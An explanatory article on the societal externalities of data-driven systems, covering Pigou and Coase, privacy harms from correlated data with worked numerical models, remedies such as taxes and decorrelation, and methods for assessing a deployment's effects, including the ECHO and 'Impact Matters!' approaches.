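# Societal externalities of data-driven systems: how they are identified, weighed and addressed

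## What counts as an externality of a data-driven system

A data-driven system is one whose outputs depend on collecting and analysing large amounts of data. Examples include a city's network of traffic sensors, the software a bank uses to score loan applicants, and the large AI models behind chatbots. All of them affect people who never chose to use them. Air-quality sensors that a council installs to manage traffic may also help a researcher who studies asthma. A data centre may serve customers on another continent while straining the water supply of a nearby town. Economists call these side effects externalities, which are benefits or costs that fall on someone outside the transaction or decision that caused them and that the price does not reflect.

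Some features of data make externalities common. The Nuffield Foundation (2020), a British charity that funds social research, points out that many people can use the same data at once without using it up, and that a dataset can gain value when someone combines it with others. The collector may earn nothing from that gain. Collecting or using data can also cause harm, and the collector may pay nothing for it.

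Since the mid-2010s, researchers and governments have used the concept of an externality to list and value the effects of data-driven systems on society. The concept fits some of these effects poorly because its economic definition rests on prices, and many of the effects that worry people most, such as discrimination, have no price.

### Private cost and social cost

The private cost of an activity is what the people who carry it out pay for it. The social cost adds whatever everyone else bears. Economists usually work with the cost of one more unit, the marginal cost:

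marginal social cost = marginal private cost + marginal external cost

Benefits follow the same pattern:

marginal social benefit = marginal private benefit + marginal external benefit

Society gains from one more unit as long as its social benefit exceeds its social cost, but buyers and sellers compare only their private benefits and costs.

Suppose competing firms sell a routing service to operators of delivery vans, each with one van. Serving one more van costs a firm £3.50 a day, and competition holds the price at that level. The first operator would pay up to £10 a day for the service, the second £9, the third £8, and so on. Seven operators subscribe, because the seventh values the service at £4 and the eighth at only £3.

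Now suppose the service sends every van down a quiet side street, where the noise and danger of each van cost the residents £3 a day. The social cost per van is £6.50, and only the first four vans are worth that much. The fifth, sixth and seventh give their operators £15 of value in total, at a social cost of £19.50. The £4.50 difference is a daily loss that neither side of the sale has any reason to consider.

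The opposite case replaces the harm with a benefit. Each van's sensors report potholes to the council free of charge, and these reports are worth £2 a day to other road users. The eighth van would then produce £5 of social benefit and the ninth £4, both above the £3.50 it costs to serve them, but neither operator subscribes. The table gives the net gain to society from each van after the third.

| Van | Value to its operator | Net gain with no side effects | Net gain with £3 harm to residents | Net gain with £2 benefit to road users |
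|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | £7 | £3.50 | £0.50 | £5.50 |
| 5th | £6 | £2.50 | −£0.50 | £4.50 |
| 6th | £5 | £1.50 | −£1.50 | £3.50 |
| 7th | £4 | £0.50 | −£2.50 | £2.50 |
| 8th | £3 | −£0.50 | −£3.50 | £1.50 |
| 9th | £2 | −£1.50 | −£4.50 | £0.50 |
| 10th | £1 | −£2.50 | −£5.50 | −£0.50 |

Textbooks show this in a diagram with quantity on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis. Demand slopes downwards, and the social cost curve lies above the private cost curve by the amount of the external cost. The market settles at the quantity where demand meets private cost, but the best quantity is lower, where demand meets social cost. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies this diagram to AI activity in general, with AI firms as the suppliers.

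The best quantity in the van example is four, not zero, so the residents still put up with £12 a day of noise and danger. The calculation shows that the operators gain more than the residents lose, but it does not require anyone to compensate the residents.

### Pigou and Coase

The standard account of externalities comes from *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. He describes cases in which one person sells a service to another and incidentally helps or hurts other people. The seller cannot charge them for the help, and they cannot enforce compensation for the harm. His examples include lamps at private front doors that also light the street, and factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing and damages their buildings. He ranked as most important the example of scientific research, whose practical uses often turn up where nobody expected them.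 Pigou concluded that the state could close the gap between private and social returns with taxes and subsidies.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that harm of this kind is reciprocal. A confectioner's machines disturb the doctor next door, but silencing the machines would harm the confectioner, so the task is to avoid the more serious harm. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the activity would continue at the same level whoever was legally liable. In the best-known example, cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer destroys $3 worth of crops. A liable cattle-raiser pays the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. A cattle-raiser who is not liable forgoes up to $3 that the farmer would pay to have it removed. Either way, the third steer costs its owner $3 and the herd ends up the same size, but the law determines which of the two is richer.

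This result holds only if bargaining is costless, a condition people often leave out when they quote it. Coase called it "a very unrealistic assumption", because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Where smoke affects a vast number of people, Coase accepted that government regulation might do better than bargaining, though it might also cost more than the harm it prevents. Most data-driven systems are more like the smoke case than the cattle case. A pedestrian recorded by a dozen shop cameras in one afternoon has no practical way to find their operators, let alone negotiate with them.

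Neither economist built the concept in its later form. Pigou never used the word "externality", as Faivre and Cen note, and the historian of economics Medema (2020) traces the idea to before Pigou. According to Medema, economists working on welfare theory in the 1950s studied externalities as violations of the conditions under which a competitive economy allocates resources optimally. They treated externalities as real policy problems again only when they turned to the environment and cities. The meaning of the term had therefore changed with its users' purposes well before anyone applied it to data.

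### Effects that pass only through prices

When a company buys a lot of electricity, the price may rise. Other customers then pay more, but electricity sellers gain what those customers lose. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and reserve the term technological externality for an effect that reaches people directly, as smoke does. A pecuniary externality moves money from one group to another without reducing the total, so it is no reason to think the market is producing the wrong amount.

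When a better method lowers prices, the owners of old plant lose, but buyers gain the same sum. Pigou used this argument against canal owners who opposed the early railways and against town councils that held back electric lighting to protect their gasworks. It also applies to a translation agency that loses its customers to an AI model. Faivre and Cen similarly hold that replacing labour with AI is not itself an externality, though they count some of its wider consequences as externalities, such as lost payroll-tax revenue and heavier demands on social support. Undergraduate textbooks typically leave out the distinction between the two kinds of effect, and *The Greatest Externality Story (N)ever Told* criticises them for it.

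Real cases often mix transfers with costs shifted onto others, and a single figure for higher bills does not separate the two. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Faivre and Cen treat rising bills like these as strong evidence of an externality. To the extent that more demand simply pushed up the price of power, that conclusion does not follow, because the increase is a transfer from households to generators. Other parts of their case are stronger. Utilities build capacity for data centres that then use less than expected, and regulators may let them recover the cost from residents whose own use has not changed. Local taxpayers often pay for upgrades to the grid. Water utilities keep prices low so that everyone can afford water, so the price a data centre pays barely reflects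 scarcity, and its neighbours may face shortages.

Market power further complicates the distinction, because price effects cancel out only where competition keeps prices close to cost. Leaving aside the side street, suppose one company takes over the whole routing market in the example above. Its most profitable price is £7 a day, at which four operators subscribe. Together they pay £14 a day more than before, which is a transfer to the company. The other three operators drop out and together lose the £4.50 a day of net benefit they used to get from the service, and no one else gains it. A data-driven system that helps one seller push out its rivals can therefore leave society poorer even if it harms people only through prices. Pigou likewise held that monopoly creates additional divergences between private and social returns.

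The two problems can also offset each other. If each van again causes £3 of harm on the side street, the monopolist's four vans are exactly the right number. The monopolist has corrected the noise problem by accident, so an official who charged for the noise but ignored the monopoly would push the number of vans below four.

### From "externality" to "impact"

The most systematic attempt to apply the concept to data was BYTE, a three-year project that began in March 2014 with European Commission funding. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists its subject as the "economic, legal, social, ethical and political externalities" of big data. As Cuquet, Vega-Gorgojo and colleagues (2017) explain in *Societal impacts of big data*, the project started from the OECD's definition, under which production or consumption imposes costs or benefits on others "which are not reflected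 in the prices charged", and broadened it to include social, ethical, legal and political effects. It attributed these effects to what people do with data rather than to the data itself, and counted future risks and opportunities as well as existing effects.

The concept may not survive this move. Many data-driven systems belong to hospitals, city governments and relief organisations that charge no price, so the condition that the price fails to reflect an effect excludes none of their effects. The economic analysis also looks for the best amount of a harmful activity, which is usually more than zero, as with the four vans. Someone who regards discrimination as a violation of rights will not accept that there is a best amount of it. Faivre and Cen encounter this problem in policy, conceding that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation altogether. Pigou saw a related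 problem, that some uncompensated burdens are hard to express in money, but deliberately passed over it as a distinction of only formal importance. That may be fair for a smoky chimney, but it is harder to accept for a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity.

The European researchers acknowledge the other difficulty themselves. An externality falls on an outsider, and with big data it is often unclear where an organisation ends. Cuquet and colleagues admit "a certain arbitrariness" in deciding who the affected third parties are. In the project's summary report, *Big data for good*, Cuquet, Vega-Gorgojo and colleagues (2017) call the boundary "often arbitrary" and say that they sometimes included internal effects for that reason. The boundary matters to economists because, as Coase argued, a landowner who controls a whole tract takes account of how each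 use of it affects the others, with no need for a bargain. Similarly, if a hospital merges with the laboratory that analyses its records, their effects on each other stop being external, although the patients may notice no change.

One way to make the definition of a third party less arbitrary is to base it on decisions instead of organisations. A third party is then any person or organisation that a system affects but that took no part in the decision to build, sell or use it. This includes a neighbour who walks past a doorbell camera. It can also include a company's own employees, such as a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by a scheduling program.

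Cuquet and colleagues instead replaced "externality" with "impact", which covers effects both inside and outside the organisation. This did not change their results. *Societal impacts of big data* and *Big data for good* contain the same table of 18 kinds of effect, with the same plus and minus signs, under the heading "impacts" in one and "externalities" in the other. British work has kept closer to the economic meaning. The British government's summary page, *Value of data research reports 2022* (2022), limits externalities to effects beyond the organisation that uses the data, although *Data Use Externalities*, a study for the government by Vaze, Ioramshvili and colleagues (2022), equates them with "wider social impacts".

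The broader word, "impact", has practical advantages. Researchers can record every effect that people report without first settling who counts as an outsider, and effects on employees stay on the list. The drawback is that calling an effect an impact gives no reason for concern. An externality is an effect that the people in charge have no financial reason to consider, so one can predict that they will do too much of what harms others and too little of what helps them. They may already consider an impact with great care. For example, the European table marks "improved efficiency" as positive in five of its six cases, and in oil and gas production this includes lower operating costs. Those savings go first to the oil companies, which need no encouragement to pursue them. Anyone who adds up such a list to measure benefits to society will count private gains as public ones, and may also count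 transfers through prices. A list of impacts can still be used to weigh public benefit and harm if each entry also records who bears the effect and whether it works only through prices.

### Effects compared with what, and spread over whom

Attributing an effect to a deployment (one system used in one place for one purpose) requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the deployment. If a family installs a smart thermostat in a mild winter after a cold one, its heating bill will fall, but the thermostat's effect is the difference between that bill and what the family would have paid in the same mild winter with the old thermostat.

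Pigou gives an early example of what goes wrong when harm is assessed without a counterfactual. He believed that factory work by mothers around the time of childbirth injured their children's health, yet districts where many mothers did such work sometimes had no higher infant mortality. Pigou attributed this to poverty. Mothers in those districts worked because their families were poor, and a family whose mother stayed at home was likely to be poorer still. The counterfactual to a mother's factory job was the same household without her wage, so Pigou argued that any ban on the work should come with relief for the families that lost the income. Data-driven systems raise the same issue whenever they replace something. The counterfactual to an automated benefits check is usually a check by a clerk, who also makes mistakes, rather than no check at all.

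Effects can also be diffuse, meaning small for each of many people, or concentrated, meaning large for each of a few. If a routing service reduces traffic on a main road and saves 30 seconds a day for each of 100,000 drivers who do not use the service, the total is more than 800 hours a day, but hardly any of those drivers will notice. The same service has a concentrated effect if it sends traffic past a dozen homes all night.

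Local effects can be diffuse or concentrated. Faivre and Cen correctly describe the effects of data centres as highly localised and the demand for AI as widespread and distant, but a $27 increase across all the households that a utility serves is still a fairly diffuse cost, whereas interrupting the water supply of a few homes beside the site is a concentrated harm. A risk can be both diffuse and concentrated, depending on when one looks at it. A leak of medical records that will ruin one patient in ten thousand is a small risk to each patient beforehand and a disaster for a few of them afterwards.

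## How one person's data affects other people

Data about one person often carries information about others. Someone who sends a DNA sample to a genealogy company reveals part of a sibling's genome, and speed data from one driver's phone reveals a traffic jam to the drivers behind. A data externality is an effect that one person's data has on other people, either by revealing something about them or by making other data more useful. As with other externalities, markets tend to produce too much of the harmful kind and too little of the beneficial kind.

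### What one record reveals about someone else

Suppose a platform wants to estimate a trait, such as a taste for luxury, in two people, Ann and Ben. Across the population the trait follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between Ann's trait and Ben's is r. With no data, the platform's best guess about Ben is 0, and its average squared error is 1. If Ann discloses her exact trait, x, the best guess about Ben becomes r times x, and the average squared error falls by r², to 1 − r².

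At a correlation of r = 0.8, the platform has 64% of what it could learn about Ben before he discloses anything, and his own record can add the remaining 36%. The share it has in advance is r², so a weak correlation between two people reveals little, only 9% at r = 0.3.

### Why the price of data falls

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a platform buys users' data with take-it-or-leave-it offers. In its two-user example, the first user values privacy at half of what the platform gains from the information, and the second can value it much more.

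Suppose the platform gains £10 from knowing one person's trait completely. Ann values her privacy at £5 and Ben values his at £16, and losing part of it costs them the same share of that value. If their traits were unrelated, the platform would buy Ann's record for £5 and Ben would keep his. That would be the best outcome, with a net gain of £5.

Now let r = 0.8. Once Ann sells, Ben has lost 64% of his privacy, worth £10.24 to him, and he cannot get it back. He gives up only the other 36% by selling his own record, so he accepts £5.76. His sale also reveals 64% of Ann's trait, so the platform has to pay her only £1.80. The platform gets £20 worth of information for £7.56.

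| Who sells | Platform | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Ann only | £11.40 | £0 | −£10.24 | £1.16 |
| Both | £12.44 | −£3.20 | −£10.24 | −£1.00 |

The platform buys both records because that earns it £1.04 more, and the three of them are £1 worse off in total than if nobody had sold.

In the general model, a user's price is the value she puts on privacy multiplied by the extra information her own record reveals. The more other people share, the less her record adds, so prices can only fall as more people sell. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that records are noisy. Each one equals the trait plus random noise with variance 1, which gives

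price = v × (σ² − I)² / (σ² + 1 − I)

where v is the user's value of privacy, σ² is the variance of her trait and I is the information that other people's records have already leaked about her. Noise softens the fall in price, because a second imprecise reading is still useful even when two people are identical.

| Correlation | Ben's price if records are exact | Ben's price if records are noisy |
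|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 33% |

*Each price is a percentage of what Ben could charge if Ann had not sold.*

People can be sharing the right amount of data even when its price is low. If Ben valued his privacy at £8, both records should be sold, and the correlation between them would only shift money from the users to the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market reaches the best outcome if the data of everyone who values privacy above the platform's gain is uncorrelated with anyone else's. The market fails when such a person's data is correlated with that of people who sell at a low price and she values her privacy highly enough.

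Even weak correlations can make a data market harmful when many people sell. In another example, ten people value their privacy at 90% of the platform's gain, so they all sell their data. Each has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of ten outsiders, who value privacy at four times the platform's gain. Together, the ten noisy records remove about 4% of the uncertainty about each outsider. The outsiders' losses then exceed everything gained from the sellers' data, so closing the market would be an improvement.

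The model assumes that the platform can steer users to the outcome it prefers. At prices of £1.80 and £5.76, Ann and Ben could instead both refuse, because Ann would lose £5 if only she sold. If the platform had to offer her the full £5, it would do better to buy only her data, and Ben would still lose £10.24. The model also assumes that the platform's profit is a gain to society. If the platform just takes that revenue from other businesses, the true total is lower.

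Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A user can limit what others reveal about her by joining a platform with fewer people like her. Users may then split between two platforms even though they would all get better service on one.

### What sellers do with the information

Acemoglu and colleagues take people's dislike of disclosure as given. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021), in *The Economics of Social Data*, derive it from prices. In their model, consumers are unsure how much a product is worth to them, and each has some imperfect information about it. A data broker buys this information and passes it both to the producer, who sets personal prices, and to all the consumers, who learn about their own needs. When everyone else shares, the effect on one consumer is

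½ × (G_all − G_own) − ⅜ × G_others

Each G is the share of the variation in her willingness to pay that one of three sets of data explains: everyone's, her own, or everyone's except hers. The first term is her gain from choosing better, and the second is her loss from the producer's better-informed pricing.

If Ann and Ben already know their own tastes, the first term is zero because they have nothing to learn. If willingness to pay has a variance of 1 and r = 0.8, each loses ⅜ × 0.64 = 0.24 from the other's sharing, but the broker pays each of them only ⅜ × 0.36 = 0.135.

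The effect is positive for patients whose needs for a therapy are unrelated but who all misjudge its risks in the same way. The producer learns nothing about one patient's needs from other patients' data, but the patient can use that data to correct the shared error. If her own information explains half of the variation and everyone's combined information explains nearly all of it, she gains about 0.25. But the broker cannot profit from this data, so the market does not supply it.

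A new technology that everyone values equally falls between these cases. With many consumers, other people's data reveals almost everything to both sides. The formula is then positive only if a consumer's own information initially explained less than a quarter of the variation.

The externality remains when names are removed from the data. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the broker prefers anonymous data because it is cheaper to acquire. Participants then no longer face personal prices, but a consumer who refuses to take part faces the same price as if the data had names, predicted from everyone else's data. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each person falls towards zero, while the broker's revenue keeps rising. These results assume a single broker, a single producer and consumers who look alike before any data is collected.

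Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, examines the disclosure of data that a firm already holds. A retailer tells an insurer about one customer, and the insurer changes its prices for similar people who have never dealt with the retailer. In Sun's example, with the figures scaled up to pounds, people value a policy at either £960 or £320. The insurer charges £960 to anyone with more than a one-third chance of having the higher value, and £320 to everyone else.

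One stranger starts with a 31.25% chance, so she pays £320. A quarter of the time, the retailer reveals that its customer is a big spender. This raises the insurer's estimate for the stranger to 37.5% and her premium to £960. On average she loses £60. The insurer gains £10 of that, and the other £50 is a net loss, because she sometimes goes without a policy she values at £320. Another stranger starts at 35% and faces a premium of £960. Three quarters of the time, the disclosure lowers the insurer's estimate to just under a third, and she gains £158 on average.

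Sun proves that the harm is greatest for people whom the disclosure barely pushes over the threshold. The effect depends on the insurer's market power and disappears if identical sellers compete on price. The model also leaves out the cost of claims, so it describes how insurers might exploit willingness to pay, not how they price risk.

### Why individual consent does not correct the problem

Consent gives Ben control over his own record, but the harm to him comes through Ann's. He loses £10.24 whether he sells or refuses, so the £5.76 he accepts does not measure how much he values his privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that such low prices make it seem that people care little about privacy.

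*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that firms can take what they learn from people who consent and apply it to those who refuse, and that refusing can itself raise suspicion.

Pal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network*, illustrate the scale of these effects with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app, and the company inferred information about more than 50 million people, at least 185 for every user who had agreed. This was possible partly because one person's data correlates with other people's, and partly because the app could read users' news feeds and messages, which include what other people wrote.

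Giving people ownership of their data would not help Ben either, because Ann could sell hers. To strike the kind of bargain Coase described, Ben would have to negotiate with everyone whose data resembles his. Coyle and Diepeveen (2021), in *Creating and governing social value from data*, object to individual property rights partly because much data is not about isolated individuals. They add that a platform could pay each person for data and still keep the extra value that comes from combining it.

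### Remedies that follow from the models

A tax on data sales can restore the best outcome if the rate differs from person to person. Taxing Ben's sale at anything above £1.04 would stop the platform from buying his record, and the total would rise from −£1 to £1.16. Ben would still lose £10.24, because the tax corrects the amount of sharing without compensating him. To set the rates, the authority would need to know how each person's data correlates with other people's and how much each person values privacy. A flat tax requires less information, but it blocks any worthwhile sale whose gain is smaller than the tax.

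Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to remove the correlation before the sale. A trusted intermediary collects everyone's records and transforms them so that the data it passes on about willing sellers reveals nothing about people who refuse. For Ann and Ben, it would sell Ann's trait minus r times Ben's, which is uncorrelated with Ben's trait.

In the two-person case, this method must reduce the information about the seller, although Acemoglu and colleagues state that it leaves that information unchanged. A record that reveals nothing about Ben can explain at most 36% of Ann's trait, because she shares the other 64% with him. The method still does better than the tax here. Ann's transformed record is worth £3.60 to the platform, her lost privacy is worth £1.80, and Ben loses nothing, so the total gain is £1.80. The practical difficulty is that the method needs a trustworthy intermediary to hold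 everyone's raw data.

Sun proposes a different kind of consent, in which each person can veto the use of other people's records in setting her own price. For the two strangers described above, unrestricted disclosure yields a combined net gain of £111 and a ban yields nothing. A veto yields £161, because only the stranger who would lose uses it. This assumes that both strangers know the insurer's initial estimate of them and how a disclosure would change it, which few real customers do. The veto would also need legal force, since the insurer profits from using the data in both strangers' cases.

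Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a similar right, which would let users decide whether the advertisements and services they receive may use other people's data. Differential privacy also limits inference, by adding noise so that results barely depend on any one person's record. It protects Ann from being singled out, but it does less for Ben, because a pattern that holds across thousands of people is still detectable despite the noise, and a firm can apply it to him. Limiting the purposes for which firms may use data addresses his problem more directly, since the limits can forbid the harmful use no matter who supplied the data.

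### Gains from using the same data many times

Economists call data non-rival because one person can use it without leaving less for everyone else. Letting one more person use a dataset costs almost nothing, so any charge that turns away a user wastes value. But somebody has to pay for collecting and maintaining the data. Suppose a digital map costs £900 a year to maintain and nothing to copy, and three firms value it at £600, £400 and £200. The map is worth £1,200 to them in total, but no single price covers its cost. The best price, £400, attracts two firms and brings in £800.

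Although data is non-rival, a dataset's value to one user can depend on who else has it. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that a company may gain less from customer data if its competitors buy the same data, while organisations that work together may gain more. A firm may therefore pay for exclusive access even though sharing would cost nothing.

The gains from combining data eventually level off. Thousands of patients' records can show where an epidemic is spreading when a single record cannot, but after some point another record may add almost nothing. Data also has option value, meaning it is worth keeping for uses nobody has yet identified. That value is hard to predict, and it gives companies a reason both to preserve data and to hoard it.

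Coyle and Diepeveen's framework has two lenses for analysing a dataset. The economic lens covers externalities, whether the holder can exclude others, returns to additional data, depreciation, fixed and marginal costs, and the other investments users must make. The information lens covers the data's origin, type, subject, sensitivity, generality and accuracy, and how easily it links to other data. The two lenses interact. For example, standard formats make data easier to combine but can make it less valuable to a holder that profits from exclusivity.

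They apply the framework to British transport and mapping data, using two decades of policy documents and 13 interviews. Bus and rail companies at first resisted publishing their timetables, because outsiders could then monitor their performance and the companies could no longer sell the data. The government pressed them to publish when their contracts came up for renewal, and by 2012 its Transport Direct unit had obtained data and permission to reuse it from more than 100 providers. *The Value of Data* (Bennett Institute and ODI, 2020) reports that Transport for London spends about £1 million a year on open data that saves travellers time worth £70–90 million.

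Progress was slower at Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, because it had to finance itself and pay the government a dividend. It charged users its average cost, which was far above the cost of supplying one more user, and sold products that competed with those of its own customers. In 2010 it released a set of free datasets but kept charging commercial users for its most detailed maps. The agency bore the costs of opening data that benefited businesses and citizens across the country.

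Coyle and Diepeveen conclude that the result was probably worse for society than wider access would have been. Their evidence shows why the agency restricted its data, but not how much value was lost. They acknowledge that nobody can yet say which policy would have been best.

### When sharing both helps and harms

A single record can both help and harm other people. A phone that reports its location helps nearby drivers avoid a jam, but it can also reveal where its owner's companions spent the night. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the gain and the loss reach the same consumer, so they can offset each other. In Sun's example, one stranger gains £158 and another loses £60, so the gain does not compensate the person who loses.

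A platform may collect too much personal data because the price is too low, and then share too little of it with researchers because it cannot charge for all the benefits. These two market errors do not cancel out, and correcting either one would not correct the other.

Sometimes it is possible to keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm. A traffic map needs the average speed on each road, not a record of each driver's journey. This is harder in medical research, because when a study links a gene to a disease, the same inference that helps patients also exposes participants' relatives.

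## Finding the effects of a single deployment

An assessor of a real deployment has to find out whom the system affects, whereas an economic modeller decides this in advance. The assessor decides what counts as part of the system, lists the people it could affect, works out what would have happened without it and gathers evidence. The assessor then records each effect, who bears it and how good the evidence is.

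Official guides order these tasks differently. The Government of the Netherlands' *AI Impact Assessment 2.0* (2024) covers a system's purpose and expected effects before its design, so that officials can show they discussed whether using the system was desirable at all.

Suppose a council buys software that scores housing-benefit claims for likely fraud. When the software flags a claim, staff stop payment until the claimant proves the claim is valid.

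### Boundary, people and baseline

The assessment has to cover what people do with the software's output. If the council assesses the software alone, the only effect is a score, and every stopped payment counts as a staff decision and is left out. The length of the study also matters, because a three-month study would record the staff hours saved but miss an eviction that takes a year.

An assessment of a single deployment, however broad, will miss some effects. If the tax office and the council both flag the same families, each sees only the burden it places on them itself. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, warns that cumulative effects are hard to notice because they build up gradually and involve several projects that affect the same people.

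*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) divides the people affected into active stakeholders, who build, run or use a system, and passive stakeholders, who bear its effects without contributing to it. Here the active stakeholders are the supplier and the council's fraud team. The passive ones include claimants, their children, landlords whose rent goes unpaid and charities that help with appeals. Data externalities also affect people whose claims are sound but who resemble past offenders in the data.

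The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the number of errors the clerks would have made this year without the software. Suppose independent reviewers recheck the files and find that clerks wrongly flagged 200 sound claims last year, while the software wrongly flagged 300 this year. Suppose also that the number of claims rose by 10%. At their old error rate, the clerks would have wrongly flagged 220 claims this year, so a better estimate of the errors the software added is 80, rather than the 100 found by comparing the two years directly.

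The net increase of 80 wrongly flagged claimants doesn't show how many people the software affected, or who they are. If the software and the clerks would both have wrongly flagged only 60 of the same claimants, the software harmed 240 people whom the clerks would have left alone and spared 160 whom they would have flagged. The council can estimate the overlap by having clerks judge a random sample of claims without seeing the scores. If most of the 240 are parents with irregular working hours, that matters more than the net increase.

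### What each source of evidence misses

Operators know why they bought a system, what it costs and how staff use it. Interviewing them, as the BYTE project also did, is a quick way to learn much of the background. But a fraud officer rarely sees what happens to a family after the payment stops, and has some reason to stress the system's benefits.

Workshops with affected people reveal harms the council never sees, such as borrowed money or a child's missed school trip. They leave out people who cannot attend or who never learned that software was involved, and they tend to miss diffuse effects, which few people notice. A claimant can also describe the harm accurately but be wrong about its cause.

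Complaints and incident reports describe particular events that an assessor can check. But people file them only if they know something went wrong and have time to object, so complaints may fall because there are fewer errors or because the complaint form has become longer. An assessor also cannot calculate a failure rate from an incident database without knowing how many cases went well.

Audits can reveal patterns that no individual could see, such as a higher error rate for one ethnic group. But an audit that only compares inputs with outputs does not examine how people act on those outputs.

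Records of outcomes cover everyone, including people who never complain, but the operator chose the categories. Suppose 180 of the 300 wrongly flagged claimants prove their case and the other 120 give up. The council will then record 820 confirmed problems among 1,000 flagged claims, a success rate of 82%, when the true rate is 70%. The 120 who gave up lost the most, yet the council counts their cases as fraud prevented and their missing payments as savings.

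Combining the sources could help fill these gaps. The council could draw a random sample of flagged claims from its records and interview those claimants, whether or not they complained.

### Writing the effects down

A record for the council might look like this.

| Effect, compared with clerks | Who bears it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 80 more wrongly stopped payments | 240 claimants newly harmed, 160 spared | Estimated from rechecked files and a blind sample |
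| Less staff time per claim | Council (an internal benefit) | Observed in timesheets |
| Late rent | Landlords | Reported by two landlords, number unknown |
| Eligible people stop claiming | People who fear an accusation | Feared |
| Fewer people attempt fraud | Taxpayers | Hoped |

The last column prevents the common mistake of weighing a hoped-for benefit against an observed harm as though both were equally certain. A feared or hoped-for effect also needs a test. For example, the council could check for deterrence by comparing the number of new claims with the number in similar areas that still rely on clerks, although a drop might equally mean eligible people had stopped claiming.

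Transfers, such as money the council owed a family but kept, also need a label. If the family then loses its home, that is an additional harm and needs its own entry.

### ECHO: anticipating harm from known biases

Waiting for outcomes means that somebody has already suffered them. Tantalaki and colleagues designed ECHO for the period before a system exists, when changing it is still cheap. They start from five kinds of bias:

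- representation bias, where the data leaves out part of the population
- measurement bias, where a poor proxy stands in for what matters
- algorithmic bias, where design choices make errors more common for some groups
- evaluation bias, where developers test on unrepresentative data
- deployment bias, where people use a system in a way its designers did not intend

The study covered disease diagnosis and hiring, with four stakeholders in each. In diagnosis these were the patient, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. The researchers used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to suggest stakeholders and write short scenarios, which they then refined. Two fields, with five biases and four stakeholders in each, gave 40 cases.

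The judges were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and similar subjects, who first attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm. Each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per question from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. The summary table lists every harm that at least half the judges chose. If none reached half, it lists the most popular choice and any near-ties.

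For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common answer, alone or tied, under every type of bias. The share of judges who gave it ranged from 47% for deployment bias to 80% for algorithmic bias. For job applicants, the most common answer was usually a lost opportunity, which reached 72% under evaluation bias. Stereotyping was the main answer for patient groups, at 79% under measurement bias.

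These percentages are imprecise because each scenario had only about 16 responses, so one person could move a figure by six points. The researchers also tested whether the choice of harms depended on the kind of bias. Among eight combinations of field and stakeholder, the evidence that it did was strong only for patient groups (p = 0.001). Four others met a lenient threshold of p < 0.10.

Within those five combinations, Tantalaki and colleagues picked out 23 pairs of bias and harm that judges chose unusually often. If the kind of bias made no difference, about ten of the 205 possible pairs would still pass such a test by chance. One of the 23 pairs is representation bias in hiring and "technology-facilitated violence" against developers. It rests on 12% of responses, or about two people, and the researchers concede that some judges chose this harm where the scenario contained no violence.

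The students were also imagining other people's positions, so the study does not show what actual hospital managers or marginalised patients would have said. ECHO is therefore most useful for adding entries to the "feared" part of a record. The majority rule can exclude a severe harm that only a few judges recognise, so an assessor should work from the full table of responses, which Tantalaki and colleagues also provide.

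### The "Impact Matters!" audit

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an audit for systems already in use, especially systems that their owners say serve the public or the environment. Unlike ECHO, it covers benefits as well as harms. The researchers developed it over about eight months with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that audits companies' contribution to the public interest.

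The auditors first read public documents, request internal ones and talk to independent experts in the field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with the project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead. With each lead, one interview covers how the project or system works, and the other covers its social, environmental and economic sustainability. The four interviews contain 218 questions on 68 topics, including the project's theory of change (its account of how its activities should lead to the intended result), energy use, complaint channels and the reasons for using AI at all.

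The auditors code the transcripts and rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-point scale from green to red. Most questions stay the same across projects so that the results are comparable. The team has since revised the method, and HIIG, the Berlin institute that runs *Impact AI*, lists seven steps and 25 criteria on its project page.

Züger and colleagues had completed two audits when they described the method, but they did not publish the ratings with it. In *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger told Döbereiner that both projects belonged to established non-governmental organisations, one fighting disinformation and the other supporting democratic opinion-forming. In 2026, HIIG published a report on Full Fact AI, which helps fact-checkers find claims worth checking. The report covers the system's strengths and possible improvements, and makes recommendations.

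The main weakness is that all four core interviews are with project staff. The auditors interview users or affected people only where they judge it necessary and relevant. For a fact-checking tool, these people include readers and the politicians whose statements it picks out. Project owners must also agree to take part, and those who expect a bad rating have little reason to. The results could help a willing project improve, but they are weak evidence of how such projects perform in general.

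The colours also do not show how large an effect is. Züger gives the example of a company that saves resources with AI, then expands and uses them up elsewhere. Such rebound effects show up only in a later, broader evaluation.

### Official assessments in Europe and Canada

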